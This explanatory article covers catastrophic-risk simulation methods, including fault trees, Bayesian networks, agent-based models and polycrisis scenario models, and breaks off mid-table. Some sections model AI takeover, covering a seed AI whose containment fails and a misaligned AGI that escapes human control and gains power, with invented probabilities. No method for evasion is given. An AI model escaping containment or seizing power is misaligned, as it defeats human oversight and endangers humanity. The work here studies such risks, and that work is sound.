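# Combining agent-based models, game theory and Bayesian networks to simulate catastrophic risk over decades

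## What these platforms are and whether any exist

A catastrophic-risk simulation platform is a proposed kind of software that would simulate how a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could develop over several decades. It would combine agent-based models, game theory and Bayesian networks. The simulation would start from present conditions and run through years of decisions, accidents and responses. A government could compare policies by changing one, such as a treaty or a laboratory rule, and running the simulation again.

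Specialists have mostly used the three methods separately. Bragg and Popp (2021), in *Guide to Analytic Techniques for Nuclear Strategy Analysis*, a handbook for US Strategic Command, give agent-based models, game theory and a relative of Bayesian networks a chapter each, as alternatives for a planner to choose from. Farooqui and Niazi (2017), in *Game theory models for communication between agents*, complain that most of the game theory literature stays inside particular fields and does not address interacting agents as such. The case for combining methods is that real problems cross the boundaries between disciplines. Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Intelligence*, give the example of climate simulations of coastal erosion that leave out the cities and mines that help cause it.

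### The three methods on one example

Take two rival states, A and B, both developing a dangerous technology. The numbers here are invented, to show the mechanics.

A game is a formal description of players, their options and their payoffs, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose A and B can each race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. A then does best to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0).

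The game therefore has two equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. Both states prefer the equilibrium in which they hold back, but the payoffs do not determine which one they will reach.

An agent-based model simulates many individual actors who follow rules and interact, and the overall outcome emerges from their behaviour. Here the agents might be forty laboratories, two ministries and an inspectorate, with rules such as "cut a month of safety tests if a rival announces a result". Over thirty simulated years, those rules might gradually reduce testing to a level that no single laboratory chose, and in some runs an accident would follow.

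Many steps in such a model are usually random, for instance who meets whom. Bragg and Popp therefore warn that a single run has no analytic value of its own. It shows one way the system might develop, so the analyst has to look for patterns across many runs.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that form no loops, with a probability for each variable given the variables that point to it. For example, an arrow might run from "the states are racing" to "satellite photographs show a hidden test site", with the photographs having a probability of 0.6 if the states are racing and 0.1 if they are not. An analyst who starts at even odds and sees such photographs should raise the probability of a race to (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.86.

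The game gives the incentives, the agent-based model gives the interaction over time, and the Bayesian network gives probabilities that new evidence can update. Suppose the modeller runs the simulation 1,000 times with both states racing and 1,000 times with both holding back, and accidents happen in 200 of the first batch and 40 of the second. These frequencies, 0.20 and 0.04, go into the network as the probability of an accident under each condition. At even odds of a race, the overall probability of an accident is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. After the photographs, it rises to about 0.18.

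The even odds are the weak point, because somebody had to supply them rather than derive them from the game or the simulation. With the same payoffs and the same 2,000 runs, an analyst who started with a 20% chance of a race would have got 0.07 instead of 0.12 before seeing any photographs. Combining the methods doesn't remove judgements of this kind, but it does make them visible.

### Catastrophes, pathways and forecasts

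An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. A global catastrophe is very large, but humanity may recover from it. The size required is partly a matter of convention. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) use the death of 10% of the current population, some 800 million people, as a rough threshold. They avoid the term "existential risk" for most of the article because applying it requires judging which other outcomes are about as bad as extinction.

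RAND (2024), the US research organisation, uses a looser threshold, counting incidents that significantly harm or set back human civilisation at a global scale. Its assessment stems from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. A pandemic that killed 3% of humanity and broke up world trade for a decade would plausibly meet RAND's threshold but not the 10% anchor, so the same simulation runs could yield two quite different probabilities of "catastrophe".

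A risk pathway is a chain or web of events and decisions that leads from present conditions to a catastrophe. In the example, one pathway runs from mutual suspicion through a race and skipped tests to an accident, and then through the failures to contain it. Arnscheidt and colleagues criticise early work on the subject for neglecting this last stage. They argue that it treated risk as nearly the same as hazard, and so overlooked how the global system responds once a hazard strikes.

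Specialists also disagree on how to classify pathways to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several schemes for AI and describes such categories as fairly subjective. One scheme separates accidents and malicious misuse from AI systems that pursue goals misaligned with human values, and another separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. Platform builders face this problem early because each scheme suggests different variables.

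How a platform's output can be used depends on whether it is a forecast or an exploratory scenario. A forecast attaches a probability to a stated outcome by a stated date, such as "There is a 12% chance of an accident by 2056", and anyone can check it once the date has passed. An exploratory scenario works out what would follow if certain conditions held, such as "if both states race and shut out the inspectors, testing collapses within a decade", without claiming how likely those conditions are. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a study that looks ahead to 2075, describes the older forecasting methods as trend extrapolation, technology roadmaps and Delphi surveys (repeated rounds of questions to a panel of experts).

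Simulations produce scenarios, and the 200 accidents in 1,000 runs are a frequency within the model. We can treat that frequency as a real-world probability only if we have grounds for thinking the model's rules and inputs resemble the world closely enough. Bragg and Popp say an agent-based model is for insight, not "answers", and is unsuited to predicting a specific event at a specific place and time.

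### The platform as Envisioning describes it

Envisioning's *Existential Risk Intelligence Systems*, a short web page from a technology research institute, describes an ambitious platform that would combine agent-based modelling, game-theoretic frameworks, "Bayesian forecasting networks" and complex systems analysis. It would draw live data from thousands of monitoring sources and run millions of scenario variations spanning several decades. The scenarios would cover engineered pandemics, nuclear escalation, misaligned AI systems, abrupt climate change and cascading infrastructure failures. Decision-makers would use the results to compare the expected value of policies, find moments when a modest action could change the long-run course of events, and watch for early warning signs.

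Expected value is the hardest of these to produce. Computing it means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, so a platform that only explores scenarios cannot provide it. Envisioning does not explain where probabilities for unprecedented events would come from.

Running millions of simulations is also difficult in practice. The Living Library reposted a press feature on NPS1, a large agent-based disaster simulation whose initial runs each occupied a cluster of 500 microprocessors for a day and a half. At that rate, a million runs would take the same cluster about 4,100 years, and a machine a thousand times faster would still need about four. Simulations with simpler agents run faster, and the same feature quotes Jonathan Pfautz, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, on the trade-off between the complexity of each agent and the size of the simulation.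 A platform could also use a surrogate model, which is a faster model trained to imitate the outputs of a slow simulation. Either way, "millions of scenario variations" would probably mean millions of runs of a much cruder model than NPS1.

Envisioning puts the technology at readiness level 3 of 9, which on the usual scale means a proof of concept. A prototype demonstrated in its working environment would be at level 7. Yet Envisioning also reports that several national security agencies, research institutions and multilateral bodies have begun piloting these systems, and that the most sophisticated versions are in classified government programmes. These claims are hard to reconcile with level 3 unless the pilots are very limited. Envisioning names no agency or pilot and cites no evidence for either, so its page is useful only as a description of the idea.

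### What exists

In October 2026, three web and news searches and one search of research preprints found no named pilot of such a platform and no published system that combines all three methods. These few searches can't rule out that either exists, and they could not have found a classified programme.

The searches found exercises in which people, rather than software, play the parts. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, which RAND funded itself. Players acted as government policymakers in a scenario where China exploited American grievances about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* (2025) describes a half-day workshop in which faculty members responded to a series of escalating threats. It is the only one of the three exercises that its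 organisers call a pilot. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a one-day exercise in spring 2025, in which the Canadian think tank and a government body, Canada's Privy Council Office, considered possible futures for AI. All three are useful as scenario work, but none is evidence that the platform Envisioning describes exists.

The published model closest to a joined system is older. *Computational Modeling of Cultural Dimensions in Adversary Organizations* (Levis, 2010) reports on a project by George Mason University and Carnegie Mellon University for the US Air Force. The project's main demonstration was a fictional crisis between India and Pakistan in June and July 2002, with real government structures and invented events. The task was to find American actions that would calm the crisis.

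The researchers used two of the three methods, an agent-based model and a variant of a Bayesian network. A program called Construct simulated Indian and Pakistani decision-makers as agents who passed pieces of knowledge to one another. For the first episode, the researchers gave the model 450 facts, of which 50 favoured war, 100 favoured peace and 300 bore on neither, and ran a hundred trials to see how many agents adopted a pro-war belief. They concluded that the first ten days of provocations raised tension but created no clear demand for immediate action. A second program, Pythia, used a timed influence net, which is a simplified Bayesian network with time delays on its arrows. Experts supply a strength of influence for each arrow instead of filling in a full table of probabilities. The researchers used Pythia to compare how different courses of action changed the probability of the desired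 outcome over time.

The researchers joined the models by hand, comparing them and using one to correct another. This caught at least one error, when an analysis of social networks drawn from news articles and government websites showed that the experts' model of the Indian government had left out the Deputy Prime Minister. None of the tools Levis lists for the crisis solves a game. The time horizon was seven weeks, not decades, and Levis states that the approach has been used to explore possible outcomes and "has not been used to predict outcomes".

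Some of the same researchers later studied nuclear weapons. With American defence funding, Carley, Morgan and Lanham (2017) built an agent-based model of how countries acquire and use these weapons and tried it on a historical Pacific Rim scenario (*Deterring the development and use of nuclear weapons*). Morgan, Lanham and colleagues (2017) had outside experts check the results of a related model, but acknowledged that it still needed to be validated against empirical data (*Sociocultural Models of Nuclear Deterrence*).

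Other fields pair these methods in other ways. Empirical game-theoretic analysis runs an agent-based simulation to estimate the payoffs from each combination of strategies, then analyses the resulting game. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) applies this method to managing shared environments. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) includes a strategic attacker in a Bayesian network. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender estimates probabilities for the opponent's choices without assuming that both sides have reached an equilibrium. The work closest to existential risk is Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which diagrams how AI far more capable than people could cause disaster. It uses fault trees, which break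 a failure down into the combinations of events that would produce it, and influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with decisions added. Two further American efforts, the political-bargaining simulation Senturion and the DARPA programme World Modelers, also combined different kinds of model.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* similarly finds that researchers have applied such methods only "in a piecemeal fashion".

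| System | What it covers | Which of the three methods it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Levis | Fictional India–Pakistan crisis lasting weeks | Agent-based model; Bayesian network (as a timed influence net) |
| Carley and colleagues | Acquisition and use of nuclear weapons | Agent-based model |
| Morgan and colleagues | Nuclear deterrence | Agent-based model |
| *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* | Shared environments and the rules for managing them | Agent-based model; game |
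| *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* | Cyberattack and defence | Bayesian network; game (in part: a strategic opponent, no equilibrium) |
| Barrett and Baum | Catastrophe from superintelligent AI | Relatives of the Bayesian network (fault trees and influence diagrams) |

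## Defining the catastrophe, the horizon and the causal pathways

Before writing code for such a platform, the team has to decide what counts as the catastrophe, how many years to simulate and in what time steps, which actors to include and what to leave out. These decisions define the event whose probability the platform will estimate.

### The endpoint and the boundary

An endpoint is measurable if two people looking at the same simulated run would agree on whether it happened. "A catastrophe caused by AI" fails this test. Suppose a team runs a simulation 1,000 times, and AI systems take control of the world's governments in 60 runs, kill at least 10% of humanity in 20 of those, and kill everyone in 5. The probability of "an AI catastrophe" is then 6%, 2% or 0.5%, depending on which of these outcomes the reader counts as a catastrophe.

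The definition of catastrophe can also change how policies rank. For example, a licensing rule might cut the number of runs with takeovers from 60 to 30 but leave the number with mass deaths at 20, while emergency stockpiles might cut the runs with mass deaths from 20 to 5 but leave those with takeovers at 60. The licensing rule ranks higher if a takeover counts as the catastrophe, and the stockpiles rank higher if only mass death does.

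Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, because defining it raises moral questions such as the value of distant future generations. Their only position, which they admit is contestable, is that an AI system's gaining the power to dominate the world is not in itself a catastrophe. This approach works for a diagram, but the definition matters a great deal once numbers are added. In the example, this one exclusion lowers the estimate from 6% to 2%.

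A usable endpoint has a quantity, a threshold and a deadline, for instance "at least 10% of the people alive in 2026 die within five years, in a chain of events that starts before 2056". Collapse is harder to define. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest a rapid shift to a state in which the global system can no longer provide for the material subsistence of most humans. A simulation could track the share of people with enough food, but the modeller would still have to specify how fast a shift must be to count as "rapid".

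The probability of a catastrophe depends on the time horizon. A constant 1% chance each year gives a cumulative probability of about 26% over 30 years and 39% over 50, if each year is independent of the last. Neither a constant probability nor independence can be safely assumed over several decades, because technologies and treaties change.

The time step should be short enough to capture the fastest process the model has to simulate. A missile warning gives leaders at most half an hour, so a model with monthly steps cannot simulate their decision and can only include a monthly probability that some warning ends in a launch. Simulating thirty years minute by minute would take almost 16 million steps per run.

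The risks a model excludes can matter as much as those it includes. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could start a war between the United States and Russia. In the model, the risk fell when each country kept its missile submarines further from the other's border, and when forces were on lower alert for part of the time. But the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three researchers worked, cautions against recommending either measure before someone has analysed its effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, which the model excludes. For example, a country on lower alert might be a more tempting target.

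### Fault trees and influence diagrams

In a fault tree, the catastrophe is the top event, and logic gates connect it, level by level, to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the lower events do. An OR gate means any one of them is enough. If two lower events are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the upper event has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under an AND gate and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under an OR gate.

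Engineers use such trees to assess nuclear power plants. The method is attractive for studying catastrophic risk because, as Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysing the sequences of events that lead to a catastrophe can give a quantitative estimate of its risk even if it has never occurred. He also sees significant challenges in applying the method to nuclear deterrence. One obvious difference is that governments try to outguess each other, unlike the components of a power plant.

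Barrett and Baum apply the method to a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people, a process they call takeoff. Their tree has six conditions under AND gates, so a catastrophe of this kind needs all six. They assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The figures in this table are invented, and each is the probability that the condition holds by 2056, given that the ones above it do.

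| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | 0.8 |
| People build a seed AI | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 0.5 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 0.9 |

Multiplying the six gives 0.081, or about 8%.

When several experts each estimate one line of the table, it is easy to forget that each probability assumes the events above it happen. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and that containment and goal safety each fail with probability 0.8 for careless developers and 0.2 for careful ones. Each failure still has an average probability of 0.5, as in the table, but both happen together with probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, rather than the 0.25 we would get if they were independent. This raises the final answer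 from 8% to 11%. Timing could have the opposite effect. Barrett and Baum point out that building a seed AI earlier might make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but leave less time to design safe goals.

We may also be unsure which gate to use. Developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before launch or during takeoff, and nobody knows whether one success would be enough. Barrett and Baum therefore draw a gate marked "AND/OR?". If the two attempts fail with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of overall failure is 0.2 when one success is enough (an AND gate) and 0.7 when both must succeed (an OR gate). The table's 0.5 is the average with 40% weight on the AND gate and 60% on the OR gate. The final probability would be about 3% with the AND gate alone and 11% with the OR gate alone. Doubt about how a model's parts connect is called structural uncertainty, and it's better to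 report both results than only their average.

Even careful authors can confuse "and" with "or" when they define a logic gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the later containment of the superintelligence fails, but then restate the condition as though both had to fail. If each failure has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent, the probability that containment fails is 0.91 under the "or" reading and 0.49 under the "both" reading. The "both" reading fits their account better, since an AI that never takes off needs no later containment.

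Barrett and Baum add influence diagrams to show what people could do about the risk. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from a decision to each event it could change. For the decision to set up review boards for risky AI research, they draw a separate arrow to each type of seed AI, because boards might work better on brain-inspired systems, which could need large dedicated projects, than on an intelligence emerging from existing networks. If the brain-inspired route has a probability of 0.2 and all other routes together have 0.375, an OR gate gives the table's 0.5 for a seed AI. If boards halve the probability of the brain-inspired route to 0.1, the probability of a seed AI falls only to about 0.44, because the other routes stay open, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 8.1% to 7.1%.

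### A fault tree for nuclear false alarms

The nuclear model by Barrett and colleagues covers only inadvertent war, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. It leaves out unauthorised launches and deliberate first strikes.

The tree is based on the American warning procedure, and the Russian one is assumed to work in much the same way. When satellites or radar pick up a possible missile, operators hold a Missile Display Conference. If the other type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they still have high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference follows, and the president has to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response.

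At the top of the tree, an OR gate joins two branches, a mistaken launch in calm times and a mistaken launch during a crisis. In the calm branch, an AND gate requires that a false alarm reach the threat-assessment stage, that officials promote it to the attack stage, and that leaders launch. In the crisis branch, a warning from a single type of sensor may also be enough if nobody can explain it before the decision deadline. In both branches, the false alarm could also be a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country.

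False alarms recur, so the model uses rates as well as single probabilities. It treats alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random but at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one alarm in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−rate × *t*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each calm year brings one serious false alarm, officials escalate 2% of these alarms, and leaders launch in 5% of the escalated cases. The result is 0.001 mistaken launches per year. During a crisis, suppose alarms come at a rate of five a year and both percentages rise to 10%, giving 0.05 mistaken launches per year. If crises fill 2% of the time, calm and crisis each contribute about 0.001 a year, because the rate is 50 times higher in a crisis but calm lasts 49 times as long. The risk of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years is then 5.8%.

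Barrett and colleagues run their model under two assumptions, a "Danger Calm" case in which leaders might believe a false alarm in normal times and a "Safe Calm" case in which they never would. In the invented example, moving from Danger Calm to Safe Calm cuts the 30-year risk from 5.8% to 3%. Sensor data could not settle which case is right, because the cases differ on how leaders would behave.

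Barrett and colleagues take the frequency of ordinary false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. They give each uncertain input a range of values, then repeatedly draw from the ranges at random and recalculate the tree. The probability of a crisis, however, comes from outside the model, so nothing the two governments do in the simulation can change it. The model can therefore test a policy of de-escalation only if the user lowers that probability by hand.

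### Risks that feed one another

A fault tree also cannot represent a loop, because causes run only upwards to the top event. Yet many catastrophes would probably involve loops. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention that governments often respond to a jump in world food prices by restricting trade, which usually raises prices further. They call this kind of process amplification, meaning that a hazard sets off changes inside the global system that do more damage than the hazard itself. Bayesian networks cannot contain loops either, so a platform needs another way to map them.

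*Polycrisis Core Model* (2025), by Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, describes a model of polycrisis, a set of crises that make each other worse. The model, now at version 2.5, divides the world into 11 parts, such as the economy, world order, food and conflict. Each part has three to five possible states in 2040, for a total of 45. A scenario combines one state from each part, which gives 4.05 million possible scenarios.

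The team then made more than 1,800 judgements about how each state would affect every state of the other parts, scoring each effect from −3 to 3. A positive score means that one state promotes another, and a negative score means that it inhibits it. A state's scores for its effects on all the states of any one other part must add up to zero. For example, if widespread state failure gets a 3 for promoting a fragmented world order, its scores for the other four kinds of world order must total −3. The model includes feedback loops because the team scored effects in both directions, such as the effect of world order on conflict and of conflict on world order.

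The next step tests whether a scenario is consistent, meaning that each state is the one the others favour most. For example, a scenario might combine strong democracy, low violence and a fragmented world order. In this example, again with invented scores, strong democracy gives a rules-based order +2 and fragmentation −2, while low violence gives them +1 and −1. The totals are +3 for a rules-based order and −3 for fragmentation, so the scenario is inconsistent. The software replaces fragmentation and tests the new scenario, repeating this until it finds a consistent one, though the process may not settle.

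Only 11 of the 4.05 million scenarios passed the test. Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", with poverty, inequality and violence. The other two are "Mad Max", a general collapse, and "Hope", which has strong democracy and low inequality but still 2.5 to 4 degrees of warming. About 3 million scenarios end up in Illiberal Decline, 540,000 in Mad Max and 11,000 in Hope. That leaves around 460,000 that reach none of the 11, perhaps because they cycle without settling. In the model, Mad Max reinforces itself most strongly, with a score of 116, compared with 81 for Hope and 53 to 63 for the Illiberal Decline scenarios.

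The counts do not justify calling the stable scenarios the world's most probable futures, as Homer-Dixon and colleagues do. They give equal weight to every combination of states as a starting point, whereas the real world starts from only one. They also depend on how finely the team divided each part, so splitting one kind of autocracy into two would change the totals even if the world stayed the same. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar Homer-Dixon gave that November, reports his remark that the rules for moving from one scenario to the next affect the outcomes. It also describes the model as "instantaneous", so the model has no dates for events on the way to 2040.

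Homer-Dixon and colleagues defend this coarse model, built on scored expert judgements, as a compromise between quantitative and purely qualitative methods. They argue that the usual quantitative models of the economy and climate require unrealistically precise estimates of a vast number of parameters once several global systems are involved. Purely qualitative methods, such as drawing diagrams of causes, cannot weigh a strong influence against a weak one. They also expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased, and therefore to cancel out.

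The objection to models with thousands of unknown parameters is good and applies to any large agent-based simulation of the world. The claim about errors is weaker because one team made the judgements. If its members share a mistaken view of, say, autocracy, the mistake will bias hundreds of scores in the same direction. The team concedes that it can't reflect all worldviews, and it plans to release the matrix so that others can enter their own judgements.

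A larger number on the scale means more confidence in an influence, but the software adds the numbers as though they measured strength. A weak influence that everyone is sure about could therefore outweigh a strong one that they doubt. A zero can mean that there is no effect, that opposite effects balance, or that nobody knows the effect.

### Cascades month by month

*Evolution of threats in the global risk network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) models risks over time in monthly steps. It takes risks from the World Economic Forum's annual reports, such as fiscal crises and large cyberattacks, and links those that the Forum's experts considered connected. Each risk is either active or passive and may switch each month, in an alternating renewal process. A risk can also set off others linked to it.

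Niu and colleagues calculate three probabilities for each risk from *L*, the experts' rating of how likely the risk is, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the risk starts by itself is 1 − (1 − *L*)^α, the probability that an active neighbour starts it is 1 − (1 − *L*)^β, and the probability that it continues for another month once active is 1 − (1 − *L*)^γ. The same α, β and γ apply to every risk, so the model has only three numbers to fit. Niu and colleagues choose the values that make the recorded history since 2000 most likely. This method uses the experts' judgement of which risks are more likely than others without relying on their absolute figures.

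A passive risk with *k* active neighbours becomes active with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*, where *p* is its chance of starting by itself and *q* is the chance that any one active neighbour starts it. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 0.5%, the risk's chance of starting in a given month is 1% with no active neighbours and 5.8% with ten.

The links improved the fit. For the 2013 network, with 50 risks and 156 months of history, a band of 1.82 standard deviations around the model's average covered every month, compared with 2.67 without the links. This is evidence that crises spread, although it comes from the same history that Niu and colleagues used to fit the model. When they tested whether their method could recover known parameters from artificial histories, they found errors of up to 20%, after discarding the worst third of the results.

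Niu and colleagues set the threshold for an "active" risk too low for a catastrophe platform. They count high unemployment as active when the American rate exceeds 7.5%, state collapse when there is a coup or an attempted one, weapons of mass destruction when North Korea tests a nuclear device, and infectious disease during the SARS, H1N1 and Ebola outbreaks. None of these is a global catastrophe. Because each risk is either on or off, the model also can't distinguish a limited outbreak from a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. It can estimate how often ordinary crises coincide, but it would need another layer to estimate how severe they become when they do.

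It also has fewer kinds of feedback than the Polycrisis Core Model. An active risk can only make a passive neighbour more likely to start; it can't dampen another risk or delay its end.

### How many disasters before 2075?

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* examines how many major hazards, occurring together, would put humanity on a path towards extinction. The study converts five stories (a world war, a climate disaster, runaway AI, escaped synthetic organisms, and a boom followed by collapse) into growth rates for 19 indicators, including GDP and trade, and projects the indicators to 2075. It then combines the stories.

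The number of disasters needed to cause severe effects depends on how they are assumed to interact. If two disasters together do twice the damage of one, severe effects appear only after five to seven have accumulated. If disasters multiply each other's effects, the number is three to five in the study's abstract and "two or more" in its conclusion.

The number of disasters needed to put humanity on a path to extinction depends on how much more damage each one does than the last. Suppose the first disaster costs 10% of world output and a total loss of 60% puts humanity on that path (both figures are invented). If every disaster does the same damage, it takes six. If each does 1.3 times the damage of the one before, the losses are 10, 13, 17 and 22%, so four are enough. If each does twice the damage of the one before, three are enough. We can't estimate the multiplier for a nuclear war during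 a climate disaster from the historical record.

The pattern of recovery is also an assumption. When the study runs the scenarios separately, growth mostly slows and then picks up, in a pattern based largely on the Great Depression. In the world war scenario, famine in a nuclear winter cuts GDP to 20% of its 2025 level in 2070. GDP is barely back to its 2025 level by 2075, which would take growth of about 38% a year. When the study runs the scenarios together, it makes growth negative and allows only a minimal rebound before 2075. For the "monster" scenario, in which everything goes wrong, it multiplies the damage by a further 1.1 to 1.3. The finding that the world recovers from single disasters but not from several at once therefore comes largely from these assumptions.

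No scenario in the study reaches extinction, and the model measures economic decline, not deaths. The phrase "a path towards humanity's extinction" is closer to a description of a falling curve than to a measurable endpoint. A platform using the same approach would need to set a threshold number of deaths. It should also publish how many disasters it takes to reach that threshold under each value of the multiplier, including the value at which disasters do not interact.

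## Building the Bayesian network

A fault tree is awkward when one cause affects several branches, as when carelessness made containment and goal safety fail together. A Bayesian network represents a shared cause as one variable with several arrows leaving it. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

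The probability of any complete state of the network is the product of one entry from each table:

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ)

To find the probability of a single variable, we add up all the states in which it is true.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (Pilditch, 2022) gives a small example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an AI system capable enough to pursue its own goals and escape human control. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI will be feasible by some date. If it is feasible, there is an 80% chance that someone builds it, and if it isn't, nobody can. The chance that someone builds AGI is then 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%.

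We can now add a second parent, whether people have an incentive to build AGI, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, someone builds it with probability 90% given an incentive and 5% without one. The probability that someone builds AGI becomes 0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05), or about 17%.

The drop from 24% to 17% comes entirely from a change in the probability that someone builds AGI if it is feasible. The old input was 80%, and the new inputs imply 56%. Pilditch presents the drop as the correction of an error, the omission of incentive, but adding a parent doesn't lower a probability by itself. An analyst who believes the 80%, the 90% and the 5% has to put the chance of an incentive at 88%, which keeps the answer at 24%. The extra parent is therefore useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs, but it doesn't show which of them the analyst should give up.

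Every network consists of three small patterns. One is the chain, such as feasibility → building → deployment, in which the two ends are independent once we know the middle variable. If we know that someone has built AGI, learning that it was feasible doesn't change the probability that someone will deploy it.

When two events share a cause, learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. In the earlier example, containment and goal safety each failed with probability 0.8 for careless developers and 0.2 for careful ones. If we learn that containment has failed, the probability that the developer was careless rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that goal safety has also failed rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Pieces of evidence can share a cause too. Two intelligence reports from the same informant provide little more evidence than one, and an analyst who treats them as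 independent will be overconfident.

Observing a common effect, by contrast, links causes that were independent. In Pilditch's example, feasibility and incentive start out independent. Suppose the date arrives and nobody has built AGI. The probability that it was feasible falls from 30% to 16%. If we then learn that there was a strong incentive, the probability falls to 4%, since people who wanted AGI and could have built it probably would have. If we learn instead that there was no incentive, it rises to 29%.

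### How large the tables get

Each yes/no parent doubles the number of rows in a variable's probability table, so *n* such parents give 2ⁿ rows. Five parents give 32 rows and ten give 1,024, which is too many for an expert to fill in carefully.

The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR, in which each active parent gets one independent chance to produce the effect. The effect is absent only if every chance fails:

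P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

The formula has one factor for each active parent and one for the leak, *p*₀, which covers all the causes that the modeller left out. It therefore needs one number per parent plus one for the leak. The monthly model by Niu and colleagues is an example. Its leak is a risk's chance of starting by itself, and every active neighbour has the same *p*, so a risk with ten neighbours needs two numbers instead of the 1,024 rows of a full probability table.

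The noisy-OR shortcut can work well. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper posted online in 2013, describes a network for diagnosing apple trees in which late pruning, late fertilisation or a warm autumn could each cause late growth. The builders first assessed all eight combinations of these causes separately, then found that a noisy-OR with a base rate gave almost the same table. For another variable, which had more than two levels, an extended noisy-OR needed 10 numbers instead of the 54 in the full table.

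The noisy-OR rests on two assumptions, which *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) spells out for medicine. Each cause must be able to produce the effect alone, and its chance of doing so must not depend on which other causes are present. These assumptions are reasonable for diseases and symptoms but much less so for global catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large war and a worldwide harvest failure each have a 10% chance of causing a famine that kills a tenth of humanity. The noisy-OR gives 19% if both happen. A modeller who thinks the war would close the trade routes needed to relieve the famine might say 50%. The noisy-OR can't produce that figure without changing the probability for at least one cause alone, so such pairs need their own rows in the conditional probability table.

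A noisy-AND models effects that need several conditions at once, and *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) defines it in a similar way. A condition that holds always counts as met, and one that doesn't hold still has a small probability of counting as met.

### Adding time

A dynamic Bayesian network can represent feedback even though its arrows cannot form loops, because it has a separate copy of each variable for each period, or time slice. Arrows run within a slice or from one slice to a later one. For example, a race in 2030 can cause an accident in 2031, the accident can make a treaty more likely in 2032, and the treaty can slow the race in 2033. This feedback does not form a loop because the race in 2030 and the race in 2033 are separate variables.

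Modellers usually reuse the same tables for every transition, so thirty slices need no more numbers than two. This assumes the rules stay the same for thirty years. If they don't, the tables have to change with time, which requires more numbers.

Links between years can greatly change the estimated risk over decades. Suppose the risk of an accident is 10% in a year with a dangerous race and zero in a year without one, and the two conditions are equally likely, so the average risk is 5% a year. If each year's condition is independent of the other years, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is 79%. If the first year's condition lasts for all 30 years, the chance is 48%. The yearly figures are the same in both cases, so a model that only produces yearly figures can't distinguish them.

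### Pilditch's model of misaligned AI

Pilditch built a full network of 11 yes/no variables to estimate the probability that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe. Its structure is based on how courts reason about guilt. To cause a catastrophe, the AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (escape from human control) and the means (enough power). The AGI must also exist, and people need some incentive to build and deploy it.

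| Variable | Parents | Central probability for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible and affordable | None | 65% |
| A viable AGI design exists | None | 65% |
| Users can't see the AGI's dangerous features | None | 50% |
| The system around the AGI offers it the levers for a catastrophe | None | 20% |
| Users don't understand that system | None | 40% |
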